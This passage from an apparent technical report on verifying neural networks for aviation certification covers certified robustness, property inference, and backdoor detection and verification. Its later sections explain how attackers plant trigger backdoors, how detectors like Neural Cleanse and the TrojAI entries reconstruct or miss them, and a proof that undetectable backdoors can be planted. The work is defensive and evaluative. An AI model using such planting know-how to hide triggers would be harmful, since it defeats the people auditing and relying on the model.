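These designs now scale to two billion parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports 92.7 per cent standard accuracy and 81.7 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. On ImageNet, a much larger and harder collection of photographs, it reports 57.0 and 41.2 per cent.

This figure is far higher than the 35 or 40 per cent at 8/255, but the radius is much less demanding. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by just one of the 255 steps moves the picture a Euclidean distance of √3,072 ÷ 255, or about 55/255, which is outside the radius. The 8/255 limit allows every value to change by up to eight steps at once.

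Randomised smoothing can provide a guarantee for almost any classifier, because it only needs to run the network and count the answers. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses these settings for CIFAR-10:

1. Train the network on pictures with added Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation σ is 0.25.
2. To classify a picture, run the network on 100 noisy copies and pick the most common answer.
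3. Run it on 10,000 more noisy copies and count how many give that answer.
4. From the count, calculate a lower limit p for the answer's true share of the vote, cautious enough to be too high at most once in a thousand times.
5. If p is below one half, give no answer. Otherwise the answer holds for every change up to a Euclidean distance of R.

The radius is R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If 9,900 of the 10,000 copies agree, p is about 0.9865 and R is about 0.55. Even a unanimous vote gives an R of only about 0.80 with these settings. The method works because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap too much for the vote to change suddenly.

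Randomised smoothing's guarantee applies to the network's majority vote over many noisy copies of a picture, not to its answer on a single picture, and each certified answer takes 10,100 runs of the network. With a one-in-a-thousand risk of error per certificate, certifying a million pictures could produce about a thousand false certificates. DO-333 requires formal methods to be sound, so randomised smoothing would not qualify as it stands.

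### A stable answer can be wrong

For Aim 1, robustness is a real requirement, and a proof is much better evidence of it than a failed attack. But a network can meet this requirement and still give the wrong answer. As Brau and colleagues put it, a certificate for a confidently wrong answer guarantees only that the network stays confidently wrong for nearby inputs. Certified accuracy avoids this problem on test pictures by counting only certified answers that match the labels, provided the labels are right, but in use there are no labels to compare with.

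Local robustness can also be the wrong requirement. For example, the landing-gear alarm might have to sound below 500 feet when the gear is up and there is no override, and stay silent at 505 feet. Local robustness at 505 feet with a radius of 10 feet would then require silence at 495 feet too, where the alarm should sound. A network that is verified to have this property therefore violates its actual requirement.

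Researchers call it excessive invariance when a network's answer stays the same after an input change that alters the right answer. The usual attack cannot detect this, because it searches for inputs on which the network's answer changes.

The larger the radius, the more likely it is to include pictures with a different right answer. In pictures of handwritten digits, each pixel has a value between 0 for black and 1 for white, so a grey picture with every pixel at 0.5 is within 0.5 of every possible picture. A network that was robust at that radius around both a 3 and an 8 would have to give the grey picture both answers. Melis and colleagues stop at 0.3 for digits, where they reach 93.98 per cent certified accuracy. The radius has to be small enough that the right answer never changes within it, which leaves out most of the changes a camera will encounter.

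### Changes a camera would meet

*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes robustness to deliberate attacks from robustness to corruption, such as blur, rain, snow, changes in brightness and transmission errors. Researchers mostly verify robustness to attacks and test robustness to corruption on collections of corrupted images.

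Per-pixel limits describe realistic changes poorly. If a camera turns just enough to shift the picture by one pixel, the object is the same, but a pixel at a sharp edge can jump from 0 to 255. That is about 32 times the change that a radius of 8/255 allows.

Ladner and colleagues describe two competition benchmarks intended to improve on testing small input changes. In one, a second network generates slanted versions of a digit and feeds them to a digit classifier, and the specification varies the slant instead of the pixels. The guarantee covers only the slanted digits this network can generate, so applying it to real ones would require showing that they look the same.

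The other is MetaRoom, the camera benchmark on which the winner solved 99 of 100 problems. It uses a dense three-dimensional scan of a room to calculate the lowest and highest value each pixel takes as the camera moves, and each problem requires a proof over that range. The motion is realistic but tiny, for example 0.00001 metres either way along one axis or 0.00025 degrees of rotation. A proof for that movement along one axis covers 0.00002 metres, so covering one metre would take 50,000 proofs, assuming the camera never turns and nothing in the room moves.

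### The space between the pictures

Even with the right labels and a suitable distance, the proofs cover only the surroundings of the chosen pictures. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, all possible CIFAR-10 pictures form a cube with 3,072 dimensions and a volume of 1. The region within 8/255 of one picture is a smaller cube with sides of 16/255. All 10,000 test pictures together therefore cover at most

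10,000 × (16/255)^3,072 ≈ 10^−3,690

of the space. A million times as many pictures would only raise this to about 10^−3,684.

The volume of the whole cube is the wrong comparison for this calculation. Natural pictures also occupy a tiny part of the cube. Almost every point in it looks like television static, and developers need not care what a network does with static.

Even if only natural pictures count, the proofs almost certainly cover very little of their volume, though nobody can calculate that volume. A second photograph of the same dog falls within the radius of the first only if none of the 3,072 values differs by more than eight steps. Even a slight movement of the dog would change some values by more than that.

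The link between the test pictures and future ones is statistical. If the test pictures are a random sample of what the network will meet, a certified accuracy of 35.49 per cent means that the network is provably stable and correct on roughly 34.5 to 36.5 per cent of future pictures. This is useful evidence for Aim 1, but an ordinary test score supports the same inference. In both cases, the inference fails if conditions change and provides almost no information about rare inputs.

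### Robustness everywhere

Some researchers have tried to extend the guarantee to all inputs. However, local robustness cannot hold at every point unless the network always gives the same answer. A picture of a cat can be turned into a picture of a dog in steps smaller than ε, and if no step could change the answer, the network would classify both the same way.

GloRo, which Klas Leino and colleagues introduced in 2021, solves this by letting the network decline to answer. It adds an extra class with the score:

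abstain = runner-up's score + L × √2 × ε

With L = 1 and ε = 0.25, the extra class, "abstain", scores about 0.35 more than the runner-up. If the top two scores are 0.9 and 0.4, "abstain" scores 0.75 and the network answers. If the runner-up scores 0.6 instead, "abstain" scores 0.95 and the network abstains. Any answer the network gives is stable within the radius, for new inputs as well as for the test pictures.

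This is an advance on proofs around chosen pictures, because the check runs while the network is in use. But it still certifies only stability. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require knowing the right answer while the network is running, and that no current approach comes close to this.

### Does robustness reveal unintended behaviour?

Robustness also has some bearing on Aim 2. One competition benchmark, from Collins Aerospace, involves predicting how much working life an aircraft component has left. In describing it, Ladner and colleagues call assessing correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that a network has no unintended functions.

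Attacks can expose some dependencies that are not part of a network's requirements. Suppose a tester allows an attack to change only the sky behind a traffic sign, and the network's answer changes. The network then depends on the sky. If the attack may change the whole picture, the tester does not have to suspect the sky beforehand and can look at where the changes fall. Often, though, the changes spread across the picture as faint noise and do not match anything a person could name.

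A successful robustness proof rules out errors only for the input changes it covers. In the Collins benchmark, each robustness property lets only two to 16 inputs vary, while the networks have at least 400. The faulty alarm neuron, max(0, a + g + n − f − 2), shows that a proof can miss a fault even when every input varies. Suppose the inputs can take any value from 0 to 1 and the alarm sounds when the output exceeds 0.5. In the test where the alarm should sound, changing all four inputs by up to 0.1 can lower the output from 1 to no less than 0.6. In each of the three tests where it should be silent, one of a, g and n is 0 and the other two are already at 1, so the output can reach at most 0.1. The neuron is therefore provably robust in all four tests, with a certified accuracy of 100 per cent, but the alarm still fails on flight 417.

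An attack that could move the flight input f from 0 to 1 would find the fault immediately, but an engineer would permit so large a change only after deciding that the flight number should not matter. Small input changes also cannot produce the white square that triggers the backdoor in the digit network. Turning a black pixel white changes it by 1, more than three times the radius of 0.3, so a verifier could prove robustness around every clean digit without examining a picture that contains the square.

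## Can requirements be inferred from a trained network?

Property inference reverses verification by starting from the trained network instead of the requirements. A program extracts rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the output is this" from the network, and an engineer compares them with the written requirements. A rule with no matching requirement points to behaviour nobody has accounted for, as does a branch that no test exercised. Ashmore and Banks list property inference among the techniques that partly meet Aim 2, and it is the most direct substitute for the half of test coverage that Aim 2 describes.

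### From recorded activity to proved rules

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, compare the states of a network's neurons to the path an input takes through a program. They call an active ReLU neuron "on" and an inactive one "off". Two inputs that turn the same neurons on and off go through the same linear calculation, much as two inputs that take the same branches of a program run the same statements. The main procedure has six steps:

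1. Run many inputs through the network. For each one, record which neurons in a chosen layer are on and what output the network gives.
2. Learn a decision tree from these records. Each fork in the tree depends on whether one particular neuron is on, and each end point, or leaf, names an output.
3. Keep the paths that lead to a pure leaf, where every recorded input gets the same output. Each path is a candidate rule.
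4. Rank the rules by support, the share of recorded inputs that fit them.
5. Ask a verifier to prove that every input with the pattern gets that output, including inputs nobody has recorded.
6. If the verifier finds a counterexample, add the state of every other neuron in the layer that was the same for all the supporting inputs, and try again. If that fails too, fix the whole layer to match a single input, and discard the rule if even this version fails.

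### An alarm with three neurons

Suppose training produced this network for the landing-gear alarm, with every input either 1 or 0 as before:

ready = max(0, a + g + n − 2)

exempt = max(0, f)

siren = max(0, ready − exempt)

The alarm sounds if the siren neuron is on. The ready neuron is on when the altitude is low, the gear is up and there is no override. On flight 417, the exempt neuron is also on and cancels the ready neuron. These names are only for convenience, since neurons in a trained network have none.

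The four tests drawn from the requirement give these records for the first two neurons:

| Test | Ready | Exempt | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | off | sounds |
| 2, 3 and 4 | off | off | silent |

The state of the ready neuron separates the two results, so the tree produces two rules. The alarm sounds if ready is on and is silent if ready is off. The verifier proves the second rule, because siren cannot rise above zero when ready is zero. It refutes the first with the counterexample a = g = n = f = 1, which is flight 417. No test included that flight, and the verifier found it without anyone having to suspect it first.

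The exempt neuron was off in the only test that supported the failed rule, so step 6 adds that as a condition. The verifier proves the stricter rule, that the alarm sounds if ready is on and exempt is off. A reviewer can match the first condition to the requirement, but nothing in the requirement corresponds to the second.

This rule is an input property, so for every neuron it mentions, it also fixes the states of all the neurons that feed into that neuron. This turns the rule into a set of linear conditions on the inputs, a + g + n > 2 and f ≤ 0, which an engineer can read without knowing anything about the neurons.

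A layer property fixes states in only one inner layer. "If siren is off, the alarm is silent" is a true layer property, but it covers both the case where the conditions for an alarm are not met and the case where the flight is 417. Layer properties generally have more support than input properties because each combines several regions of the input space, but combining them can also merge requested behaviour with unrequested behaviour. Gopinath and colleagues warn that a layer too close to the output gives uninteresting rules, as the siren neuron does here.

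Input properties can also be inferred from a single recorded input. The method begins with a rule that requires every neuron to be in the state it had for that input. It then removes neurons from the rule, starting with the last layer, as long as the verifier can still prove the rule.

### Collision avoidance and handwritten digits

The original experiments used one of the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks and a small digit-reading network with ten layers of ten neurons:

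| Network | Rules | Support | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 1 layer property | about 109,000 of 384,221 inputs (28%) | only in a stricter form |
| ACAS Xu | 3,600 input properties | 5,532 inputs in total | all |
| Digits | 22 input properties | 1 to 3,904 of 60,000 images each | all, by construction |
| Digits | 8 layer properties | mostly 3,075 to 5,333 images each | not stated |

The 28 per cent figure applies to the rule as the tree produced it, but the verifier proved only a version that had been tightened twice. When Gopinath and colleagues used the same rule in another proof, they had to fix 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. The stricter rule may cover far fewer inputs.

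The input properties each cover very few inputs. The 3,600 for ACAS Xu came from splitting up the layer property, and each covers about 1.5 recorded inputs on average. Half of the 22 input properties for digits cover 19 images or fewer. Two of the layer properties for digits are listed as covering more than 18,000 images each, but that is about three times the number of training images for any one digit, so those figures are doubtful.

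The most useful result for Aim 2 came from checking which inputs a rule depended on. When the other aircraft was 48,608 feet directly behind and flying in nearly the opposite direction, neither aircraft's speed affected the advice "clear of conflict". Experts on the system confirmed that this property was valid and new to them, so the list of known properties had been incomplete.

Rules can also help with Aim 1 by splitting a long proof in two. A verifier first proves that every input in a region has the pattern, then proves that every input with the pattern produces the required output. For one ACAS Xu property, this reduced the verification time from 31 minutes to seven.

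### The Prophecy tool

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turned the 2019 prototype into a tool that extracts rules, tests them on separate data and runs the Marabou verifier. Its rules can constrain a neuron's value as well as whether the neuron is on.

In one example, a rule for the digit 5 covered 4,332 training images and was right for every test image it applied to. Marabou proved it in 15 seconds. But the rule concerns the network's last layer, which has one neuron for each digit, and its 12 conditions nearly require the neuron for 5 to have the highest value. A reviewer learns little more from it than from the siren rule. A rule for the digit 2, which concerns the previous layer, was harder to prove. In a total of 20 minutes, Marabou ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on the remaining three.

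These proofs also cover less than the 2019 definition suggests. The tool records the lowest and highest values of each pixel and neuron across the supporting images, and first attempts the proof only within those ranges. If that fails, it narrows the region further, to a single image if necessary.

For the three-neuron alarm, the only supporting test has f = 0, so the tool would leave flight 417 out of the region and prove the faulty rule "if ready is on, the alarm sounds". Similarly, ordinary pictures of a 5 have black corner pixels, so the proof for that digit does not apply to a picture with a white square in the corner.

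Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman also tried the tool on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. They recorded 263,168 internal values for each of 497 pictures of cars and trucks, then looked for rules that separated CLIP's correct answers from its mistakes. The best rules were right for every training picture they covered, but on test pictures the rule for correct answers was right 67 per cent of the time and the rule for mistakes was right 36 per cent of the time. With so many values and so few pictures, a decision tree can easily find a pattern that holds by coincidence.

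### The runway network

TaxiNet, a research prototype from Boeing, is a more realistic trial. It uses a picture from a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line and its heading angle. A separate controller uses these estimates to steer.

Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues, in *Case Study*, ran 13,885 simulated pictures through a version of this network. They extracted separate rules for accurate and inaccurate estimates, where accurate meant within one metre and five degrees of the true values. They kept rules with a support of at least ten pictures, which left 396 for accurate estimates and 418 for inaccurate ones. One of them reads:

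if neurons 33, 53, 64, 67 and 71 of the first dense layer are off, the distance estimate is within one metre

The rule covers 1,792 pictures, or 13 per cent. The neuron numbers don't show what these pictures have in common, so Kadron and colleagues used heat maps to show which pixels most affected the five neurons. In their example, the map highlights the area between the aircraft's nose and the centre line, which the experts expected the network to use. For a rule about inaccurate estimates, one map highlights a blue line on the ground that probably confuses the network. The map for another scene under the same rule highlights nothing.

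The heat maps worked for single pictures and short sequences, but when they were averaged over 236 pictures that fit one rule, the highlighted area almost disappeared. A heat map therefore helps a reviewer understand particular pictures, but it helps only indirectly with understanding the rule that groups them.

Kadron and colleagues could not prove any of these rules, because verifiers such as Marabou could not handle this network's design. They then used a much smaller network with 128 inputs and tried to prove that its distance estimate stays within ten metres for all pictures similar to those in a given sequence. They succeeded for 33 of 111 sequences.

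Even those proofs establish a property much weaker than the real requirement. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. An estimate of nine metres satisfies the ten-metre property even if the aircraft is exactly on the line. Kadron and colleagues chose the weaker property because a proof covers pictures nobody has recorded, for which the true position is unknown.

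### Rules about features

Rules are easier to compare with requirements if they concern features a person can name, such as a shadow on the runway. Feature-guided analysis uses the same decision trees, but people first label each picture with its features, and the trees learn which neuron values go with each feature. An engineer could then translate a requirement about shadows into conditions on neurons.

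Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, rebuilt the method independently and applied it to handwritten digits and to microscope images of three types of lymphoma. They compared their results with the original ones for TaxiNet and for YOLOv4-Tiny, a network that detects objects in road scenes. Precision is the share of pictures fitting a rule that really have the feature, and recall is the share of pictures with the feature that fit the rule. These are averages for the best single rule per feature, on test pictures:

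| Network | Precision | Recall | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.6% | 60.3% | 23.4 |
| Lymphoma images | 99.4% | 46.1% | 14.0 |
| TaxiNet | 76.6% | 61.9% | 3.5 |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | 74.3% | 32.1% | 18.1 |

The two new networks had an easier task because their features were the classes the networks had learned to recognise, or groups of those classes, such as digits containing a straight line. For six of the ten digits, the best rule uses the last layer and starts with a minimum score for the digit itself. The lymphoma data also excluded image patches that an existing network had classified with 95 per cent confidence or less.

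The road scenes are closer to the problem of open requirements. The rule for "pedestrian present" has 25 conditions. It was right for 70 per cent of the test pictures that matched it and found 35 per cent of the pictures with a pedestrian. Using it to translate a safety requirement would therefore miss most of the situations the requirement covers.

The obvious way to raise low recall is to use more than one rule. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) joins several rules for the same feature with "or". An input can reach only one leaf of a decision tree, so the rules' recalls add up. In the paper's illustration, one rule finds 2,900 of 4,000 pictures with a feature and another finds the remaining 1,100. The false alarms also add up, in this case 31 and 221 for a total of 252.

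Joining the ten rules with the highest recall raised recall on test pictures by about 26 percentage points for digits and 31 for lymphoma, while precision fell by less than one point. However, the combined rule is long, because ten rules of the average length in the digit experiments contain more than 200 conditions.

The rules were already hard to read. In the 2025 replication, Formica and colleagues describe their rules as compact and therefore likely to be interpretable by engineers, but they inferred this from the number of conditions and did not test whether engineers could understand them. One rule for the digit 0 begins "neuron 116 is above 16.14" and continues for 21 more conditions. It is short compared with the network, but a reviewer cannot check it against a requirement. The recent experiments show that rules can apply to more inputs, but they do not show that people understand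 the rules.

### Requirements in human concepts

Vision-language models offer a way to avoid neuron numbers altogether. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, designed a language in which an engineer can write rules such as:

if the network predicts "truck", then wheels > ears

The second part means that the concept "wheels" is more strongly present than "ears" in the network's internal representation of the picture. A network that classifies a picture as a truck while representing ears more strongly than wheels has probably done so for the wrong reason.

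CLIP supplies the meaning of the concepts. It converts pictures and texts into lists of numbers in one shared space, where a picture and a fitting caption point in similar directions. The method has three steps:

1. Write several captions that mention wheels, convert them with CLIP and average the results. This gives a direction c for "wheels".
2. Run a set of pictures through both CLIP and the network under examination, and fit a linear formula that translates the network's internal values z into CLIP's space.
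3. Measure how closely the translated values point in the direction of the concept:

strength of "wheels" = cosine(Mz + d, c)

M and d are the numbers fitted in step 2. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Because the check takes place in the shared space, a verifier does not have to analyse all of CLIP along with the network.

A reviewer can read these rules without training in neural networks. But the value of a proof of "wheels > ears" depends on how well CLIP represents wheels and how accurate the fitted translation is. If the translation is poor, the proof may hold for the translated values but mean little for the network. The method also loses the main advantage of property inference for Aim 2, because the engineer has to think of the concepts first. An engineer listing concepts for digits, for example, would not include a white square in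 the corner.

### When a rule matches no requirement

When a rule matches no requirement, an engineer has to judge why, much as they would for a gap in structural coverage. The requirements may be incomplete, as they were for the aircraft flying away, or the network may have learned something unwanted, as it seems to have done with the blue line. Unlike an unexecuted branch, which certainly exists in the program, a rule that no verifier has proved may also be false and reflect a coincidence in the recorded data, as the CLIP rules often did.

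A matched rule also needs care, because it describes what the network does, which may not be what it should do. If the developers recorded that the alarm stayed silent on flight 417 and nobody checked this against the requirement, the tree would produce a rule that accurately describes a fault. The runway study addresses this by using the true positions to separate rules for accurate estimates from rules for inaccurate ones. This takes the intended behaviour into account, but only for pictures whose correct answer is known.

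Many inputs also fall outside every reviewed rule. Prophecy can monitor a network in use and mark its output for each new input as probably correct, probably incorrect or uncertain, so that the rest of the system can treat uncertain cases cautiously. But with only the best rule for each digit, about 28 per cent of the test digits in the 2025 replication would fall outside the rule for their own digit.

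Keeping every rule would close most of that gap on the recorded data, but people would have to review them all. The 2019 study examined one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, and the decision trees produced 44,971 candidate rules over five layers, including 6,084 in the fifth. At five minutes per rule, reviewing the fifth layer alone would take about 500 hours.

Starting with the rules that have the most support, as the method does when it chooses what to prove, saves time and suits Aim 1, because those rules cover most of what the network will encounter. It is the wrong order for Aim 2. The 776 rules for "weak left" in that layer cover fewer than five recorded inputs each on average, and an exception for one flight would be among rules of this size, near the bottom of the list. The runway study's minimum of ten pictures would have removed it. If the recorded data contained no example from that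 flight, the trees would produce no rule for the exception, and only a proof over the full range of inputs could reveal it.

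## Can backdoor detection find behaviour nobody asked for?

A backdoor in a neural network, like the stray branch that silences the alarm on flight 417, changes behaviour only under one particular condition. The coverage record shows the branch as a line that never ran, but a network has no such line. The network that read any digit with a white square in the corner as a 7 reached full neuron coverage on pictures without the square. Ashmore and Banks list backdoor detection among the techniques that partly meet Aim 2, and cite the detector Neural Cleanse for it.

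An attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with the training examples or changing the weights directly. A company that buys or downloads a finished network seldom sees how it was trained, so most detectors examine only the network, sometimes using a few clean examples.

### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed reconstructing the trigger. Normally, a picture of a 3 needs extensive changes before a network classifies it as a 7, and a picture of a 4 needs different changes. In the network with the white square, changing the same few pixels makes any digit register as a 7. A class is therefore suspicious if unusually small changes are enough to move images into it from every other class.

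The method describes a possible trigger by a pattern, which gives a colour for each pixel, and a mask m, which gives a number from 0 to 1 for how far the pattern replaces the original:

altered pixel = (1 − m) × original pixel + m × pattern pixel

The search then has four steps:

1. Choose a class t and treat it as the attacker's possible target.
2. Find the mask and pattern that minimise the following over a set of clean pictures:

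   error(t, network's answer to the altered picture) + λ × (sum of the mask's values)

The program adjusts the weight λ so that the network puts more than 99 per cent of the pictures in class t. It repeats this for every class, then compares the sizes of the masks and flags any class whose mask is abnormally small.

For the last step, the program finds the median mask size and how far each mask is from it. The median of those distances is called the median absolute deviation, or MAD:

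anomaly index = (distance from the median size) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The program flags a class as infected if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Suppose a network with five classes has masks of size 12, 50, 60, 64 and 70. The median is 60, the distances from it are 48, 10, 0, 4 and 10, and the MAD is 10. The smallest mask has an index of 48 ÷ 14.8, or about 3.2, so the program flags its class.

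Wang and colleagues tried this on six infected networks, which recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, and on clean versions of the same networks. The index was above 3 for every infected network and below 2 for every clean one. In the digit network, the planted square covered 16 pixels, and the search returned a mask of size 12 in the same place. Two of the face recognisers came from another research group that had planted its triggers differently. For those two, the search found masks that were six to eleven times smaller than the real triggers and in other parts of the picture, but that set off the same backdoor.

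The method also flagged 23 uninfected classes, along with the infected one, in a network that recognised 1,283 people. If the mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 29 of the 1,283 would fall far enough below the median to pass the threshold of 2 by chance, so that threshold is too loose for a network with so many classes.

A recovered trigger can also help repair a network. Wang and colleagues stamped it on some training pictures, kept the correct labels, and trained each network briefly on the result. This cut the original triggers' success rate from at least 97 per cent to less than 7 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

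All this depends on the trigger being small and few classes being infected. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, a square trigger larger than 14 by 14 no longer stood out. The infected classes also stopped standing out when there were more than eight of them among the 43. The search also assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern in a fixed place. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that such methods miss triggers like a change in the style of the whole image.

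### Activations, weights and collections of networks

Other detectors look for traces of a backdoor without reconstructing the trigger. An early example, *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), compares the neuron outputs that different inputs produce. A backdoored network may label both a real 7 and a 3 with a white square as 7, but it does so for different reasons, so their neuron outputs tend to form separate groups. The method needs the poisoned training data, which the buyer of a finished network doesn't have.

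A detector can also learn from whole networks labelled clean or infected. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, feed a fixed set of specially designed images to a network and judge from its outputs whether it has a backdoor.

Weight analysis looks for backdoors in a network's weights without running the network. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a simple version for classifiers. A class that must accept any picture containing the trigger has to respond to a much wider range of internal values than the other classes do, so its positive weights in the last layer tend to have a larger total. The program adds up each class's weights and tests whether one total is an outlier. More general versions calculate many statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight and the spread, and train an ordinary classifier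 on them.

The neurons in a hidden layer can be in any order without affecting what the network does, so two networks trained separately may have learned much the same thing and still have quite different lists of weights. This makes the weights hard to compare. On one set of digit networks, sorting the weights by size before comparing them improved a detector from little better than guessing to fairly good.

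Once trained, such a detector can check a new network in seconds or minutes. But training it requires labelled networks similar to the one being checked. It also produces only a score, whereas an engineer can test a reconstructed trigger on the network.

### The TrojAI tests

IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran the largest trial of these methods in a programme called TrojAI, which began in 2020. The final report, by Reese and colleagues, appeared in January 2026. For each round, the testers trained a collection of clean and infected networks and released some of them as examples. Research teams then submitted detectors to run on networks the teams had never seen.

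The main measure was the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen infected network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the best reported results for trigger reconstruction in five rounds, beside those of one weight-analysis method:

| Task of the networks | Trigger reconstruction | Weight analysis |
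|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects in pictures | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Moving through a simple simulated world | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| The same, with a randomised world | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Recognising malicious Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Recognising malicious network traffic | 0.71 | 0.72 |

In the first four image-classification rounds, the best reconstruction methods reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.93. If the scores of clean and infected networks form two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.91 means that even a well-chosen threshold misclassifies about one network in six.

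This problem is worse in practice because backdoors are rare. In one TrojAI image collection, half of the 288 networks were infected. Suppose that only one network in a thousand is infected. A detector that misclassifies one network in six would raise about 167 false alarms per thousand networks, and would still miss the infected one a sixth of the time.

Detectors also tended to fit the round they were built for. Reese and colleagues found many of them extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data, and methods for images needed considerable work before they could handle text. Weight analysis became less accurate as networks grew, especially when a large network had a simple task, which left plenty of spare capacity for hiding a backdoor. Reconstruction took more computing. Existing programs took an average of 50 hours to scan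 one object detector, when the limit was ten minutes, although a specialised version later finished in a few hundred seconds.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Different teams repeatedly mistook the same clean networks for backdoored ones. In nine of the first twelve rounds, between 4 and 14 per cent of the clean networks were misjudged by at least half the teams, even counting only each team's best entry. In some rounds, these networks had received stronger adversarial training than the others, so making a network robust to small changes may have made it harder to recognise as clean.

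Reese and colleagues suspected that these networks had weaknesses that nobody had planted. For example, a network trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. To see how common such weaknesses were, the researchers searched for patches that would make traffic-sign classifiers misclassify pictures. Overall, patches worked about as well on clean networks as on infected ones, though the most effective small patches were more common on infected networks.

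An alarm about a clean network is an error if you are looking for sabotage, but it may be a discovery for Aim 2. If one small sticker makes a network misread most traffic signs, no requirement asked for that behaviour, whether or not anyone intended it. This is the best argument for counting backdoor detection as evidence for Aim 2. However, Reese and colleagues did not confirm that the networks the teams misjudged had such weaknesses, so some of the alarms may have been wrong.

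### Proving that no trigger exists

A failed search doesn't show that a network has no trigger, any more than a failed attack shows that it is robust. A proof could, but this is harder than the usual verification problem. Running the network once is enough to check an ordinary counterexample. Ruling out a trigger means proving that no patch works on every input, and checking even one proposed patch is a full verification problem.

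*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that the question is complete for a class of problems called Σ₂ᴾ, which researchers believe to be harder than NP. Like NP-completeness, this is a worst-case result. The exact question is also stricter than practice requires, because a real trigger only has to work on nearly all the pictures a camera might take.

Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, avoid the "every input" part by combining proof with sampling. Suppose a trigger exists that works on at least 90 per cent of pictures. The chance that it works on five random pictures at once is then at least:

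0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

So if a verifier can rule out a shared trigger for clearly more than 41 per cent of such groups of five, no trigger that good exists. The procedure for one target class is:

1. Draw five pictures at random.
2. For each position of the patch, calculate a condition that its pixels must meet to push each picture into the target class. The method uses linear relaxation for this, so the condition may be too generous but never too strict.
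3. Combine the five conditions. If they contradict one another at every position, no patch of that size works on all five pictures.
4. Repeat with new groups until a statistical test reaches a conclusion.

In the worked example, the network reads digits and has three hidden layers of ten neurons each. For the digit 0, the test ended after 95 groups, the minimum possible with the chosen settings, so the verifier must have succeeded on every group. For the digit 2, the test needed 188 groups.

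The result covers every patch of the given size, whatever its pattern or origin. In that respect it comes closer to structural coverage than any detector does. Pham and Sun found effective triggers in some networks that were supposed to be clean. But a network with 30 hidden neurons is tiny, and the method requires the same patch in the same place on every picture. Sampling also leaves a small risk that the conclusion is wrong, so it would not meet DO-333's soundness requirement without further argument.

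### Backdoors that no efficient program can detect

Some limits will remain even with better detectors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest outside firm hired to train a classifier can plant a backdoor that the customer has no practical way to detect.

A backdoor is "undetectable" here if no efficient program, given either an honestly trained network or one with the backdoor, can do noticeably better than guessing which it has. The two networks still differ, and a program with unlimited time could find the difference.

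There are two versions of the result, and they differ in what the customer may examine:

- If the customer can only run the network and look at its answers, the result applies to any classifier. Without the attacker's secret key, finding even one input on which the altered network differs from the original is computationally infeasible. The proof assumes that digital signatures are secure, as much of internet security does.
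- If the customer can examine all the weights and the training data, the result covers only certain simple training methods, in which part of the network keeps randomly chosen weights. It assumes that certain mathematical problems, which researchers have long failed to solve efficiently, really are hard.

Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the second version extends to the usual ways of training deep networks. If its assumptions hold, the theorem shows that no efficient detector can catch every backdoor in every kind of network. It does not imply that ordinary backdoors are hard to find, and the TrojAI detectors found many.

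The theorem also limits robustness proofs. Suppose a training method of this kind produces perfectly robust classifiers, and a dishonest firm produces lookalikes in which every input has an adversarial example. A sound verifier will never certify a lookalike. If the verifier is also efficient, it can hardly ever certify an honest network either, because its results could then be used to tell the two apart, so it would have to return "unknown" for nearly all honest networks.

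A customer still has options that don't depend on detection, such as controlling the training. The firm can prove mathematically that it ran the agreed procedure, provided the customer or another trusted source supplies the random numbers. This works if the firm only provides computing power, but it is much harder if the customer is also paying for the firm's expertise in designing the procedure.

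Another option is to disable a possible backdoor without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a form of randomised smoothing, in which added noise can neutralise a backdoor if the customer knows how large a change the attacker makes to the input. An attacker who knows about the noise can plan for a larger change, and enough noise to stop that might make the network useless. Training the network a little further is less promising, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that some undetectable backdoors survive it.

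### Language models

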